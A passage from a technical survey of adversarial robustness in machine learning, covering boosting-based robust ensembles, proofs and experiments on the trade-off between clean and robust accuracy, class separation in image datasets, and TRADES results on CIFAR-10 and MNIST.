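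*Spectral-Prior Guided Multistage Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Highly Accurate PDE Solutions* (2025) keeps the root-mean-square scaling. In *Projection-based segregated, iterative, and multi-stage physics-informed neural network for incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), Zhang, Ling and colleagues say the standard method is hard to apply to the full equations of incompressible flow, in which velocity and pressure depend on each other. They alternate between solving linear equations for velocity and pressure, and add a new velocity network in each round. This improved accuracy on a steady flow in a cavity and on a flow that changes over time.

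### Gradient boosting

Statisticians used residual fitting long before these networks. Boosting combines many weak models, each only slightly better than guessing, into a strong one. Friedman's gradient boosting, from 2001, works with any differentiable loss:

1. Start with a simple prediction F, such as a constant.
2. For each training example, compute the slope of the loss with respect to F.
3. Train a small model, usually a decision tree, to predict the negative of this slope.
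4. Add a multiple of the model's output to F, and return to step 2.

The negative slope of the squared loss ½(y − F)² with respect to F is the residual, y − F. Residual fitting is therefore gradient boosting with squared loss. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh, and Wang and Lai, use networks instead of trees.

For classification, F has one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the negative slope for each class is the label minus the predicted probability, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These are the same residuals as in Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh's procedure, which does not specify how to train on the negative ones.

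Gradient boosting fits a new model to these targets with a squared error and adds the model's output to the scores, not to the probabilities. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.7 for the correct class and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others. If the new model predicts its targets exactly and boosting adds its output in full, they become 0.788, 0.137 and 0.075, which still add up to 1.

When an example's correct class already has a probability of 0.99, the target for that class is only 0.01, so later models mainly correct wrong and uncertain predictions. The target never reaches zero, so boosting can keep raising the correct class's score. This increases the margin m, but the Lipschitz constant L can also grow, and the guaranteed radius depends on their ratio.

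Decision trees raise a further problem because they are discontinuous, as Mulle and colleagues point out. A tree divides the input space into boxes and gives one constant output in each, so its output jumps at the edges. It therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, although the size of the jumps still limits the total change. If 100 trees each jump by 0.02 near the same input, a small step across all those edges can change their sum by 2.

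### Boosting for attacked inputs

The targets in ordinary gradient boosting depend only on predictions at the training points. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, changed the measure of error so that the whole neighbourhood counts. For an example with correct class y and some wrong class y′, a classifier scores

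- −1 if it predicts y at every point within the perturbation radius;
- +1 if it predicts y′ at some point within the radius;
- 0 if it makes mistakes there but never predicts y′.

Boosting repeatedly gives more weight to the examples and wrong classes that cause errors. Suppose that, for some fixed γ > 0, a training procedure can find a classifier whose average score is at most −γ for every such weighting. Abernethy and colleagues prove that some weighted vote of these classifiers is then correct at every point within the radius of every training example. For example, suppose each of three classifiers is correct throughout the neighbourhoods of two out of three images, which gives each a robust accuracy of 67%. If two of the classifiers are correct throughout each image's neighbourhood, the majority vote of all three has a robust accuracy of 100%.

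Checking the condition requires a separate search for each wrong class, or nine searches per image with ten classes. A stricter version needs only one search per image, for any wrong prediction, but it requires a weighted robust accuracy of at least (1 + γ)/2, slightly more than half. That is hard for a "weak" model to reach on CIFAR-10, where Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of at most 45.8% on test images. The theorem concerns training images, on which accuracy can be higher, but boosting may put most of the weight on the hardest ones.

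Abernethy and colleagues also derived a practical version from Friedman's method and compared it with PGD-based adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They reported better results in a fraction of the training time. Their theorem does not cover accuracy on new images, and they omitted bounds for it because the existing ones are too loose for deep networks.

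### Classifiers that cover for each other

A vote can be robust even if none of its members is. In this example, an image has three altered versions within the radius, and each of three classifiers gets one of them wrong:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | right | right | wrong |
| Classifier B | right | wrong | right |
| Classifier C | wrong | right | right |
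| Majority vote | right | right | right |

Every classifier fails the condition of Abernethy and colleagues on this image, since each one makes a mistake within the radius. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker condition that holds here. It puts weights on individual altered inputs instead of whole neighbourhoods. However the weight is divided among the three versions, the classifier that errs on the version with the least weight is right on at least two thirds of the total.

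Zhang and colleagues look for the vote with the largest minimum robust margin. The margin at an altered input is the share of votes for the correct class minus the largest share for any other class, and the minimum is taken over all training examples and all changes within the radius. In the table, the margin is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the weights of the classifiers and the other chooses the most damaging inputs. They prove that no other boosting framework can guarantee full robust accuracy on the training data under a weaker condition.

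In their experiments, the ensembles outperformed earlier ones, including that of Abernethy and colleagues, as well as large single networks. A loss function derived from the same idea improved existing forms of adversarial training. Such results need to be tested with strong attacks, because many earlier ensemble defences failed against better attacks. Zhang and colleagues broke one such defence from 2020. Networks trained separately often make mistakes on the same altered inputs, and a vote cannot help if all three classifiers fail on version 1.

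### The error at the worst nearby input

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 at a training image and 0.30 at the worst input within the radius. In ordinary gradient boosting, the next model's target for this class is 0.05 at the training image, so there is almost nothing left to learn there. At the worst nearby input, the target is 0.70.

Ordinary residuals stay fixed while the next model trains, but with that target, the worst input can move as soon as the correction changes the prediction. The search then has to start again, which requires an attack on each example. If the attack misses the worst input, the measured error is too small, much as the million validation points missed the largest error in Mulle and colleagues' experiment.

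A regressor whose error is small throughout a neighbourhood is also stable there. If its output stays within ι of the target c throughout the neighbourhood, any two outputs there differ by at most 2ι, so no separate stability penalty is necessary. A constant function is also stable, but its stability does not reduce its measured error.

The worst-case error can also stay above zero no matter how many models are added. Houses A and B from the earlier example are worth 30 and 25 and lie 0.5 apart. With a radius of 0.3, the point halfway between them is in both neighbourhoods. Any output there is off by at least 2.5 for one of the houses, even though ordinary residual fitting could predict both prices exactly.

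In classification, neither boosting theorem applies when the same overlap occurs. If a point lies within the radius of two training examples with different labels, a classifier's prediction at that point can match at most one of the labels. When each example has half the weight, the classifier's accuracy is at most 50%, but both theorems require slightly more.

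## A constructed dataset on which robustness costs accuracy

Overlap between the neighbourhoods of differently labelled examples limits robust accuracy but not clean accuracy, so the two can conflict. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a dataset on which the two must conflict and the loss of accuracy is easy to calculate.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

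Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

The inner maximum is the loss at the worst input within the radius. The outer minimization selects the weights that make this loss lowest on average. Neither problem can be solved exactly for a deep network, so in practice PGD approximates the maximum and gradient descent approximates the minimum.

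Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on the data set that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. One might expect it to improve clean accuracy, because each altered input keeps the label of the original, which makes adversarial training resemble ordinary training with extra, especially confusing examples.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

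- The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

Let d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean as each feature, 0.03y, but a standard deviation of only 1/√d = 0.01. It has the wrong sign only if it is more than three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that outputs the sign of the average is right on 99.87% of inputs.

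An attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 towards the wrong label. This shift is small compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1, but it moves the average of the features by the full 0.06, from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%.

The first feature is much harder to attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1. With p = 0.95, three classifiers compare as follows:

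| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 2η |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the first feature | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate combination of all features | 99.95% | below 1% |

The first classifier is locally robust at every input the distribution can produce, but it misclassifies one in twenty of them. The most accurate classifier possible is locally robust at almost none of these inputs.

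### Why no classifier escapes

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p)

if ε is at least 2η in the l∞ norm. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% (δ = 0.01) therefore caps robust accuracy at 19%, and one of 96% caps it at 76%. At 95% the cap is 95%, which the first feature alone achieves. The theorem applies to every classifier, including neural networks of any size trained on unlimited data.

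The proof divides the unaltered inputs by whether the first feature is right. Let a be the classifier's error rate on inputs where the feature is right, and b its error rate on inputs where the feature is wrong. The clean error is then pa + (1 − p)b.

The attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which gives these features exactly the distribution that belongs to the label −y. Take an input with label +1 whose first feature is right. After the attack, it looks just like an unaltered input with label −1 whose first feature is wrong. The classifier answers −1 for such inputs except when it errs, which happens at rate b, and only those errors are correct answers for the attacked input. By the same argument, its accuracy on attacked inputs with a wrong first feature is a. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

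pb + (1 − p)a.

If the clean error is at most δ, this sum is largest when a = 0 and b = δ/(1 − p), which gives the theorem.

With the numbers above, the first feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can err on at most a fifth of these, so on at least 80% of them it must follow the weak features instead of the first. It does the same on attacked inputs that look identical to these, where the weak features are misleading, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

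This result depends heavily on the attack radius. If the attacker can shift each weak feature by only η/3 = 0.01, the average keeps a mean of 0.02y, two standard deviations from zero, and the averaging classifier is still right on 97.7% of attacked inputs, which is more accurate than using the first feature alone.

### What ordinary and adversarial training learn

A second theorem concerns linear classifiers trained with a support vector machine's loss, which penalises every example whose margin is below 1. When η ≥ 4/√d and p ≤ 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training with ε ≥ 2η gives the weak features zero weight, so clean and robust accuracy both equal p.

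A weak feature with weight w adds ηw to the margin on average, but the attack can subtract εw. Once ε exceeds η, the feature lowers the average margin under the worst-case attack. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) concludes more generally that a feature is useful to a robust classifier only if it still predicts the label after the allowed change.

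### Experiments with images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training at ε = 0.2 gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. On the training images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.38% to 94.05% and raised robust accuracy from 13.69% to 76.05%. The published test figures for the adversarially trained classifier contain an error, since robust accuracy (74.65%) cannot be higher than clean accuracy (70.05%).

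For deep networks on CIFAR-10, they compared adversarial training with a mixed version in which half of each training batch is unaltered. Ordinary training gave 92.20% clean accuracy and a robust accuracy below 1% at each of these radii:

| l∞ radius | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust | Mixed: clean | Mixed: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
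| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

Clean accuracy falls as the radius grows. At 8/255, the mixed batches recover about five points of clean accuracy but lose more than four points of robust accuracy.

Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 99.36% after adversarial training at an l∞ radius of 0.1, compared with 99.31% after ordinary training. It fell noticeably only at a radius of 0.3, to 97.37%. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on a few MNIST images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. With more images, the improvement disappeared, and then adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

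These experiments show that adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy on images, but they don't show that the loss is unavoidable on this data. The theorem relies on an attack that makes one class look exactly like the other, and Yang and colleagues object that real image classes are too far apart for an attack to do this.

### An exact trade-off in linear regression

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) calculates the whole trade-off for regression. Each input x is a vector of independent standard normal features. The target is y = ⟨x, θ₀⟩ + noise, where ⟨x, θ₀⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by the true coefficients θ₀, and the noise has variance σ². A model with coefficients θ predicts ⟨x, θ⟩.

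An attacker who can change x by up to ε in the l2 norm can move this prediction by up to ε‖θ‖, and will move it away from the target. An error of size |r| thus becomes |r| + ε‖θ‖. Squaring and averaging gives

clean error: S = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

attacked error: S + 2√(2/π) × ε‖θ‖√S + ε²‖θ‖².

The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. The clean error is lowest at θ = θ₀, while the last two terms of the attacked error favour small coefficients. Javanmard and colleagues prove that every best compromise multiplies all the true coefficients by the same factor c. For σ = 1, ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, which match the values in their plots after rescaling, the formulas give:

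| Factor c | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Reducing the coefficients by a fifth raises the clean error by 4% and lowers the attacked error by about 10%. Reducing c below 0.52 raises both errors. At c = 0 the model's output is constant, so no attack can change it, but its attacked error is higher than at c = 0.52 because its clean error is large.

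The attacked error compares the prediction at the altered input with the target of the original input, so it also counts changes in the true function's value as errors. If σ = 0, the true coefficients give exact predictions for every input, altered or not, yet their attacked error is 0.25.

Even so, without noise the conflict disappears at this radius, and c = 1 minimises both errors. Shrinking then creates errors where there were none, and the attack enlarges them. With noise, a small amount of shrinking reduces the attack's effect by more than it increases the clean error, because the reduction is proportional to 1 − c and the increase is proportional to its square.

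### Few examples and many

These curves assume that one can choose θ freely. Javanmard and colleagues also worked out what adversarial training achieves with n examples and k coefficients when both are large. Their prediction closely matched simulations with 1,000 coefficients. As n/k grows, adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off.

The effect of adversarial training on clean error depends on n/k, the number of examples per coefficient. With fewer examples than coefficients, adversarial training at a small or moderate ε lowers clean error because the term ε‖θ‖ keeps the coefficients small, which limits overfitting. With ten examples per coefficient, there is little overfitting to prevent, and clean error barely changes at first, then rises quickly as ε increases. Tsipras and colleagues observed the same reversal on MNIST.

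Adversarial training also moves the point at which overfitting is worst. In ordinary least squares, the clean error peaks when there are about as many coefficients as examples. As ε increases, the peak shifts towards more coefficients per example.

### When the best predictor has no conflict

Robust training can raise the error on clean inputs even if some predictor is perfect on both clean and perturbed inputs. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* for linear regression without noise, where the allowed perturbations never change the correct target.

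In their three-dimensional example, with numbers filled in, the true coefficients are (4, 0, 4), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 4. Many coefficient vectors fit it, and the training method picks the shortest, (0, 0, 4). An altered version of the input, (1, 1, 0), also has the target 4. The shortest vector that fits both inputs is (2, 2, 4).

The new data point is correct and brings the first coefficient closer to its true value, but it moves the second from its true value of 0 to 2. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 10. The clean error then rises from 1 × 4² = 16 to 1 × 2² + 10 × 2² = 44. If both mean squares were 1, it would fall from 16 to 8. The error rises because favoring short coefficient vectors spreads the correction evenly over the two coefficients, even though an error in the second adds ten times as much to the clean error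 as an equal error in the first.

More labelled examples would determine the coefficients and remove the problem. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the training set grows. In the regression result of Javanmard and colleagues, however, more data makes adversarial training more harmful. Both patterns can occur in one problem. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, Min and colleagues proved that for weak attacks the gap first widens and then closes as data is added.

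### Help from unlabelled data

Unlabelled inputs reveal which features vary most, and robust self-training uses this information:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled data.
2. Let it label a large number of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

In the example, the new model must give the same prediction for an input and its altered version, so its first two coefficients must add up to 4. Among the coefficient vectors that satisfy this, the new model uses the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. Since the second feature varies more, most of the correction goes to the first coefficient, and the result is about (3.64, 0.36, 4). Its clean error is about 1.5, far below both 16 and 44.

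Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its clean error. They also tested robust self-training on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and an l∞ radius of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES, a form of robust training, by splitting robust error into clean error and boundary error.

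| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improve both accuracies of both robust methods, so at least part of the drop in accuracy came from a shortage of data. But with the same extra images, adversarial training is still 4.6 points less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary training.

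For rotations and small shifts of the image, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% even without unlabelled images. Adding unlabelled images raised it to 95.8%. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, describe a later result by Xing that extends the benefit of unlabelled data for robustness to two-layer networks.

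### Too simple a class of models

A trade-off can also arise because the classifier is too simple. In Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019), each feature equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. With 100,000 features, those that match the label outnumber the others by 2,000 on average, so the sign of the sum of all the features is almost always right. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000 and reverse its sign.

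Rounding each feature to the nearer of −1 and +1 before adding them up undoes the attack completely. The resulting classifier is both accurate and robust, but it is no longer linear. Linear classifiers face a real conflict: one that uses a single feature withstands the attack but is right only 51% of the time, and each further feature improves clean accuracy while giving the attacker more to work with. For linear classifiers that weight each feature by 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

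robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

for some constant γ > 0, so the robust error approaches 100% as the clean error approaches zero.

Rounding cannot help on the data set of Tsipras and colleagues. The weak features can take any value, and the attack gives them exactly the distribution of the other class, so it leaves no trace that rounding could remove.

Robustness can require far more extra complexity than a rounding step. In a second construction, the label is a hard-to-compute function g of a string of bits, and one additional feature reveals the label with a signal of size ε. An ordinary classifier reads that feature and makes no errors. An attacker can erase the feature, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits, which can take exponentially long.

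These constructions show that limited models can cause the conflict, but not that they cause it for images. Adversarial training made Mądry and colleagues' small MNIST networks give the same answer for every input, which is evidence that capacity matters. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that limited capacity explains the whole effect, because deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels.

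### How far the decision boundary moves

With no limit on complexity, the cost of robustness vanishes as the radius shrinks, at least for sufficiently regular data. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, describe a two-class classifier by the region in which it predicts class 1. They compare the region with the lowest clean error, A₀, with the region A_ε that minimises the robust error. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest one has to go from a point in either region to reach the other. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most

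- C√ε if the boundary of A₀ may have corners;
- Cε if the boundary is smooth.

The constant C depends on the data distribution, the norm and the part of the space considered. The theorem assumes that the two classes have continuous densities and that the difference between these densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

Corners are worse because every input within ε of the decision boundary counts towards robust error, so adversarial training favours short boundaries. Rounding off a corner at scale r shortens the boundary in proportion to r, which reduces robust error by about εr. It also misclassifies an area of about r², where the densities differ by about r, which adds about r³ to the error. The two effects balance when r is about √ε.

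An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072, making ε a million times smaller lowers that bound by less than half a percent. The same change lowers the new bounds by factors of a thousand and a million. When the boundary is smooth, the added clean error is at most proportional to ε², because the misclassified strip is about ε wide and the two classes are almost equally likely there.

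The theorem also has a version for finite data, but in ten dimensions with ε = 0.1, even the weaker bound requires about 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Morris and colleagues say that the result of Tsipras and colleagues applies to linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two theorems are still compatible. The first feature in the constructed dataset takes only the values −1 and +1, so the classes have no continuous density. More importantly, Morris and colleagues let ε shrink while the distribution stays fixed, whereas Tsipras and colleagues set ε to twice the weak features' mean. With 10,000 weak features, even a radius of 0.06 is large relative to that mean.

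## Image classes far enough apart for robustness and accuracy together

Robustness trades off against accuracy on the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues because a small attack can make one class look exactly like the other. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in four sets of real images and found them much larger than the usual perturbation radius. They concluded that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on such images, and that the training methods cause the drop in accuracy.

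### How far apart the classes are

A dataset is r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. Two neighbourhoods of radius r around such examples can touch but not overlap. Yang and colleagues looked for the closest pairs of images with different labels, in the l∞ norm:

| Data set | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training image | Usual radius ε |
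|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

On CIFAR-10, neighbourhoods of radius 0.031 around two images do not overlap if the images are more than 0.062 apart. The closest pair of images from different classes is more than three times that distance apart. The margin is smallest on SVHN, where the closest pair is about one and a half times the necessary distance apart.

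These figures leave out a few training images. One SVHN image appears twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5, so no classifier can be right about both copies. Another is so noisy that its label is clearly wrong. Removing three of the 73,257 images raises the minimum distance from zero to 0.094. For Restricted ImageNet, the figures leave out two very noisy images and three pairs of identical images with different labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

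Classes in other kinds of data are not always this far apart. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) covers 13 non-image data sets and reports that five contain examples with nearly identical features but different labels. Separating the classes in the worst of these five, even by a tiny distance, requires discarding 32% of its examples.

For images, separation in l∞ is a fairly weak condition. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if any of their 3,072 pixel values differs by 54 of the 255 brightness steps, and photographs of different scenes nearly always differ by that much somewhere. When Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label, the minimum distance between classes in the CIFAR-10 training set fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice the necessary 0.062. Classes can therefore be separated at the usual radius even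 when their labels are random and nobody could predict them for new images.

### A classifier built from distances

If the classes are r-separated, a classifier exists that is correct throughout radius r. Its score for class i at an input x is

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i)/r,

and it predicts the class with the lowest score. Let x be an input of class y, and let x′ be an altered version less than r away.

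1. Since x belongs to class y, the distance from x′ to class y is less than r.
2. Any input z of another class is at least 2r from x. The detour from x to z by way of x′ is at least as long as the direct route, and its first leg is shorter than r. The second leg, from x′ to z, is therefore longer than r.
3. Class y has the lowest score at x′, so the prediction is correct.

At a distance of exactly r, two classes can tie. The scores are also stable, because moving the input by d changes each distance by at most d and each score by at most d/r. The margin result from the first section therefore applies with L = 1/r.

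If the whole of CIFAR-10's image distribution were as well separated as its training set, a cat image altered by 0.031 would still be at least 0.181 from any image of another class. The classifier's decision boundary would run through the gaps between the classes, where no real images lie.

### Why the proof does not help with learning

The scores depend on the distance to every possible cat image, including images that nobody has taken. When only a training set is available, the obvious substitute is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example.

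This substitute comes with a guarantee only if a training image of the right class is close enough. Suppose the nearest one is at distance a from a test image, and training images of other classes are at least 2r away. After a change of size ε, the right class is at most a + ε away and the others at least 2r − ε, so the prediction is certainly correct if

a < 2r − 2ε.

With the smallest test-to-training distance on CIFAR-10, this gives 0.220 − 0.062 = 0.158. Few test images have a neighbour that close. In the random-label measurement, the average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label was 0.475. Since about nine in ten training images had a different label, this is roughly the distance to the nearest training image, whatever its label.

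*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that on r-separated data, the nearest-neighbour classifier becomes both accurate and robust as the number of training examples grows without limit. The paper also constructs a weighted vote among training examples that becomes accurate but never robust, so separation does not make every accurate method robust, even with unlimited data.

The number of examples needed can also depend strongly on the width of the gap. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that when a linear classifier can separate the data with a margin of exactly r, learning a robust classifier may take a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, even where learning an accurate one takes fewer. If the margin is somewhat larger than r, the number of examples needed no longer depends on the number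 of dimensions.

Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary network architectures can represent a robust solution. They trained networks with access to the test images and reached robust accuracies of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. The networks are flexible enough to be correct around nearly every test image they have seen, but this is little evidence of how they would perform on images they have not seen.

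### The reply to the constructed dataset

Yang and colleagues object that the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated. Its weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, so the two classes overlap. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues also applies only to attacks at least as large as the distance between the class means, while attacks on images are much smaller than the distances between images of different classes.

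The first point is correct, but measuring a sample would not reveal the overlap. In the version with 10,000 weak features, an attack of size 0.06 defeats every highly accurate classifier. Yet in a sample of 50,000 examples, any two examples from different classes almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. Separation at this radius requires a difference of only 0.12, so the sample passes the test by a far wider margin than CIFAR-10 does.

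The second point compares the distance between class means in the constructed data with the distance between individual images. In the constructed data, the class means are only 0.06 apart, although individual examples are more than 4 apart. The table's distances between individual images do not show whether an attack shifts many weak features together.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions, while they measured only samples. They argue that nearby images of different classes must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. Human vision is better evidence that an image classifier can be both robust and accurate, because people usually recognise the object in a photograph and changes of a few brightness steps rarely affect their answer.

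### TRADES and its weight β

If a good classifier exists, the methods that fail to find it need explaining. Yang and colleagues compared several, including TRADES, which minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + β × max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where the maximum is over all x′ within the perturbation radius. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second compares the network's output at x with its output at the nearby input where the two differ most. Adversarial training compares the output at x′ with the correct label y, but y does not appear in the second term of TRADES.

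The weight β sets how much stability counts relative to correctness. With β = 0, TRADES is ordinary training. Only the first term penalises wrong answers, however large β is.

### Results on CIFAR-10 in 2020

The comparison used a large residual network and a radius of 0.031. Yang and colleagues also estimated the local Lipschitz constant by searching near each test image for the input with the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaging these ratios. Gradient regularization, another method compared, penalises a steep loss around the training inputs. Dropout switches off a random share of the units, here 20%, at each training step to reduce overfitting.

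| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.74% | 21.32% | 25.26% | 28.53 |
| Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% | 93.45% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 88.26% | 28.01 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 91.23% | 13.05 |
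| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.69% | 52.32% | 78.81% | 8.13 |

Every robust method lost about nine points or more of clean accuracy. More stable networks tended to be more robust, but the Lipschitz estimate does not reliably predict robustness. Gradient regularization and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same estimate, yet TRADES has twice the robust accuracy.

The robust accuracies come from a PGD attack with only ten steps, so they are probably too high. A stronger attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn for 20 steps, lowered the figure for adversarial training to 42.11%. TRADES with β = 6 fell to 46.05% without dropout and 49.72% with it. The ranking of the three did not change. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference as small as dropout's 0.23-point gain in clean accuracy is weak evidence of a real improvement.

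The largest differences in the table are between training and test images. Adversarial training made the network correct throughout the neighbourhoods of 93% of the training images, but only 44% of the test images. This difference is called the robust generalization gap. Yang and colleagues consider it the main reason practice falls short of their theorem, and they recommend combining robust training with methods against overfitting, such as dropout.

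Dropout narrowed the gap between robust training and test accuracy for TRADES from 42.65 to 26.49 points, mostly because robust training accuracy fell by 12.4 points. Robust test accuracy rose by only 3.7 points. On SVHN with β = 3, dropout cut the gap from 33 points to 8 and raised robust test accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. But the network was no longer robust on much of its training data, so further measures against overfitting could not have brought robust test accuracy near 100%.

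### More stability with less correctness

On MNIST, a small network with two convolutional layers became less accurate as β rose, even though its outputs became more stable. The attack is again ten-step PGD, with a radius of 0.1:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lipschitz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, adversarial | 99.31% | 97.21% | 8.84 |
| Small, TRADES, β = 1 | 99.26% | 96.60% | 9.69 |
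| Small, TRADES, β = 3 | 98.96% | 96.66% | 7.83 |
| Small, TRADES, β = 6 | 97.54% | 93.68% | 2.87 |
| Larger, adversarial | 99.48% | 98.03% | 6.09 |
| Larger, TRADES, β = 6 | 99.59% | 98.73% | 1.36 |

In the small network, TRADES with β = 6 has a Lipschitz estimate about a third that of adversarial training, but it is less accurate on both measures. Its clean error is 2.46%, compared with 0.69% for adversarial training.

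Errors on unperturbed images account for only half of the difference in robust accuracy. The share of images that the network classifies correctly but not stably also rose, from 2.10% to 3.86%. Flatter scores alone do not keep a label from changing, and the penalty probably shrank the margins of some images even more than it shrank the slopes of their scores.

Overfitting cannot explain this result, because the small network classified only 97.50% of its training images correctly too. The stability term kept it from fitting them. The larger network had enough capacity for both terms, and with β = 6 it was more accurate, more robust and more stable than its adversarially trained counterpart.

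### Robust around the training images only

CIFAR-10 networks fit the training neighbourhoods but fail elsewhere. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) respond to the argument from separation in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They prove that a ReLU network can be correct throughout the neighbourhoods of N separated training examples in d dimensions with roughly N × d weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million weights.

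Being correct throughout the neighbourhoods of new examples can require a far larger network. Li and colleagues show that for some separated distributions, the network's size must grow exponentially with the input dimension d, even when a linear classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs. A flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly and still pass very close to many inputs, so a robust boundary has to bend around the data. If the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the size grows exponentially with k instead.

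Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a classifier that fits what happens in practice:

- Within the perturbation radius of a training example, it outputs that example's label.
- Everywhere else, it gives the same answer as an ordinary, accurate but fragile classifier.

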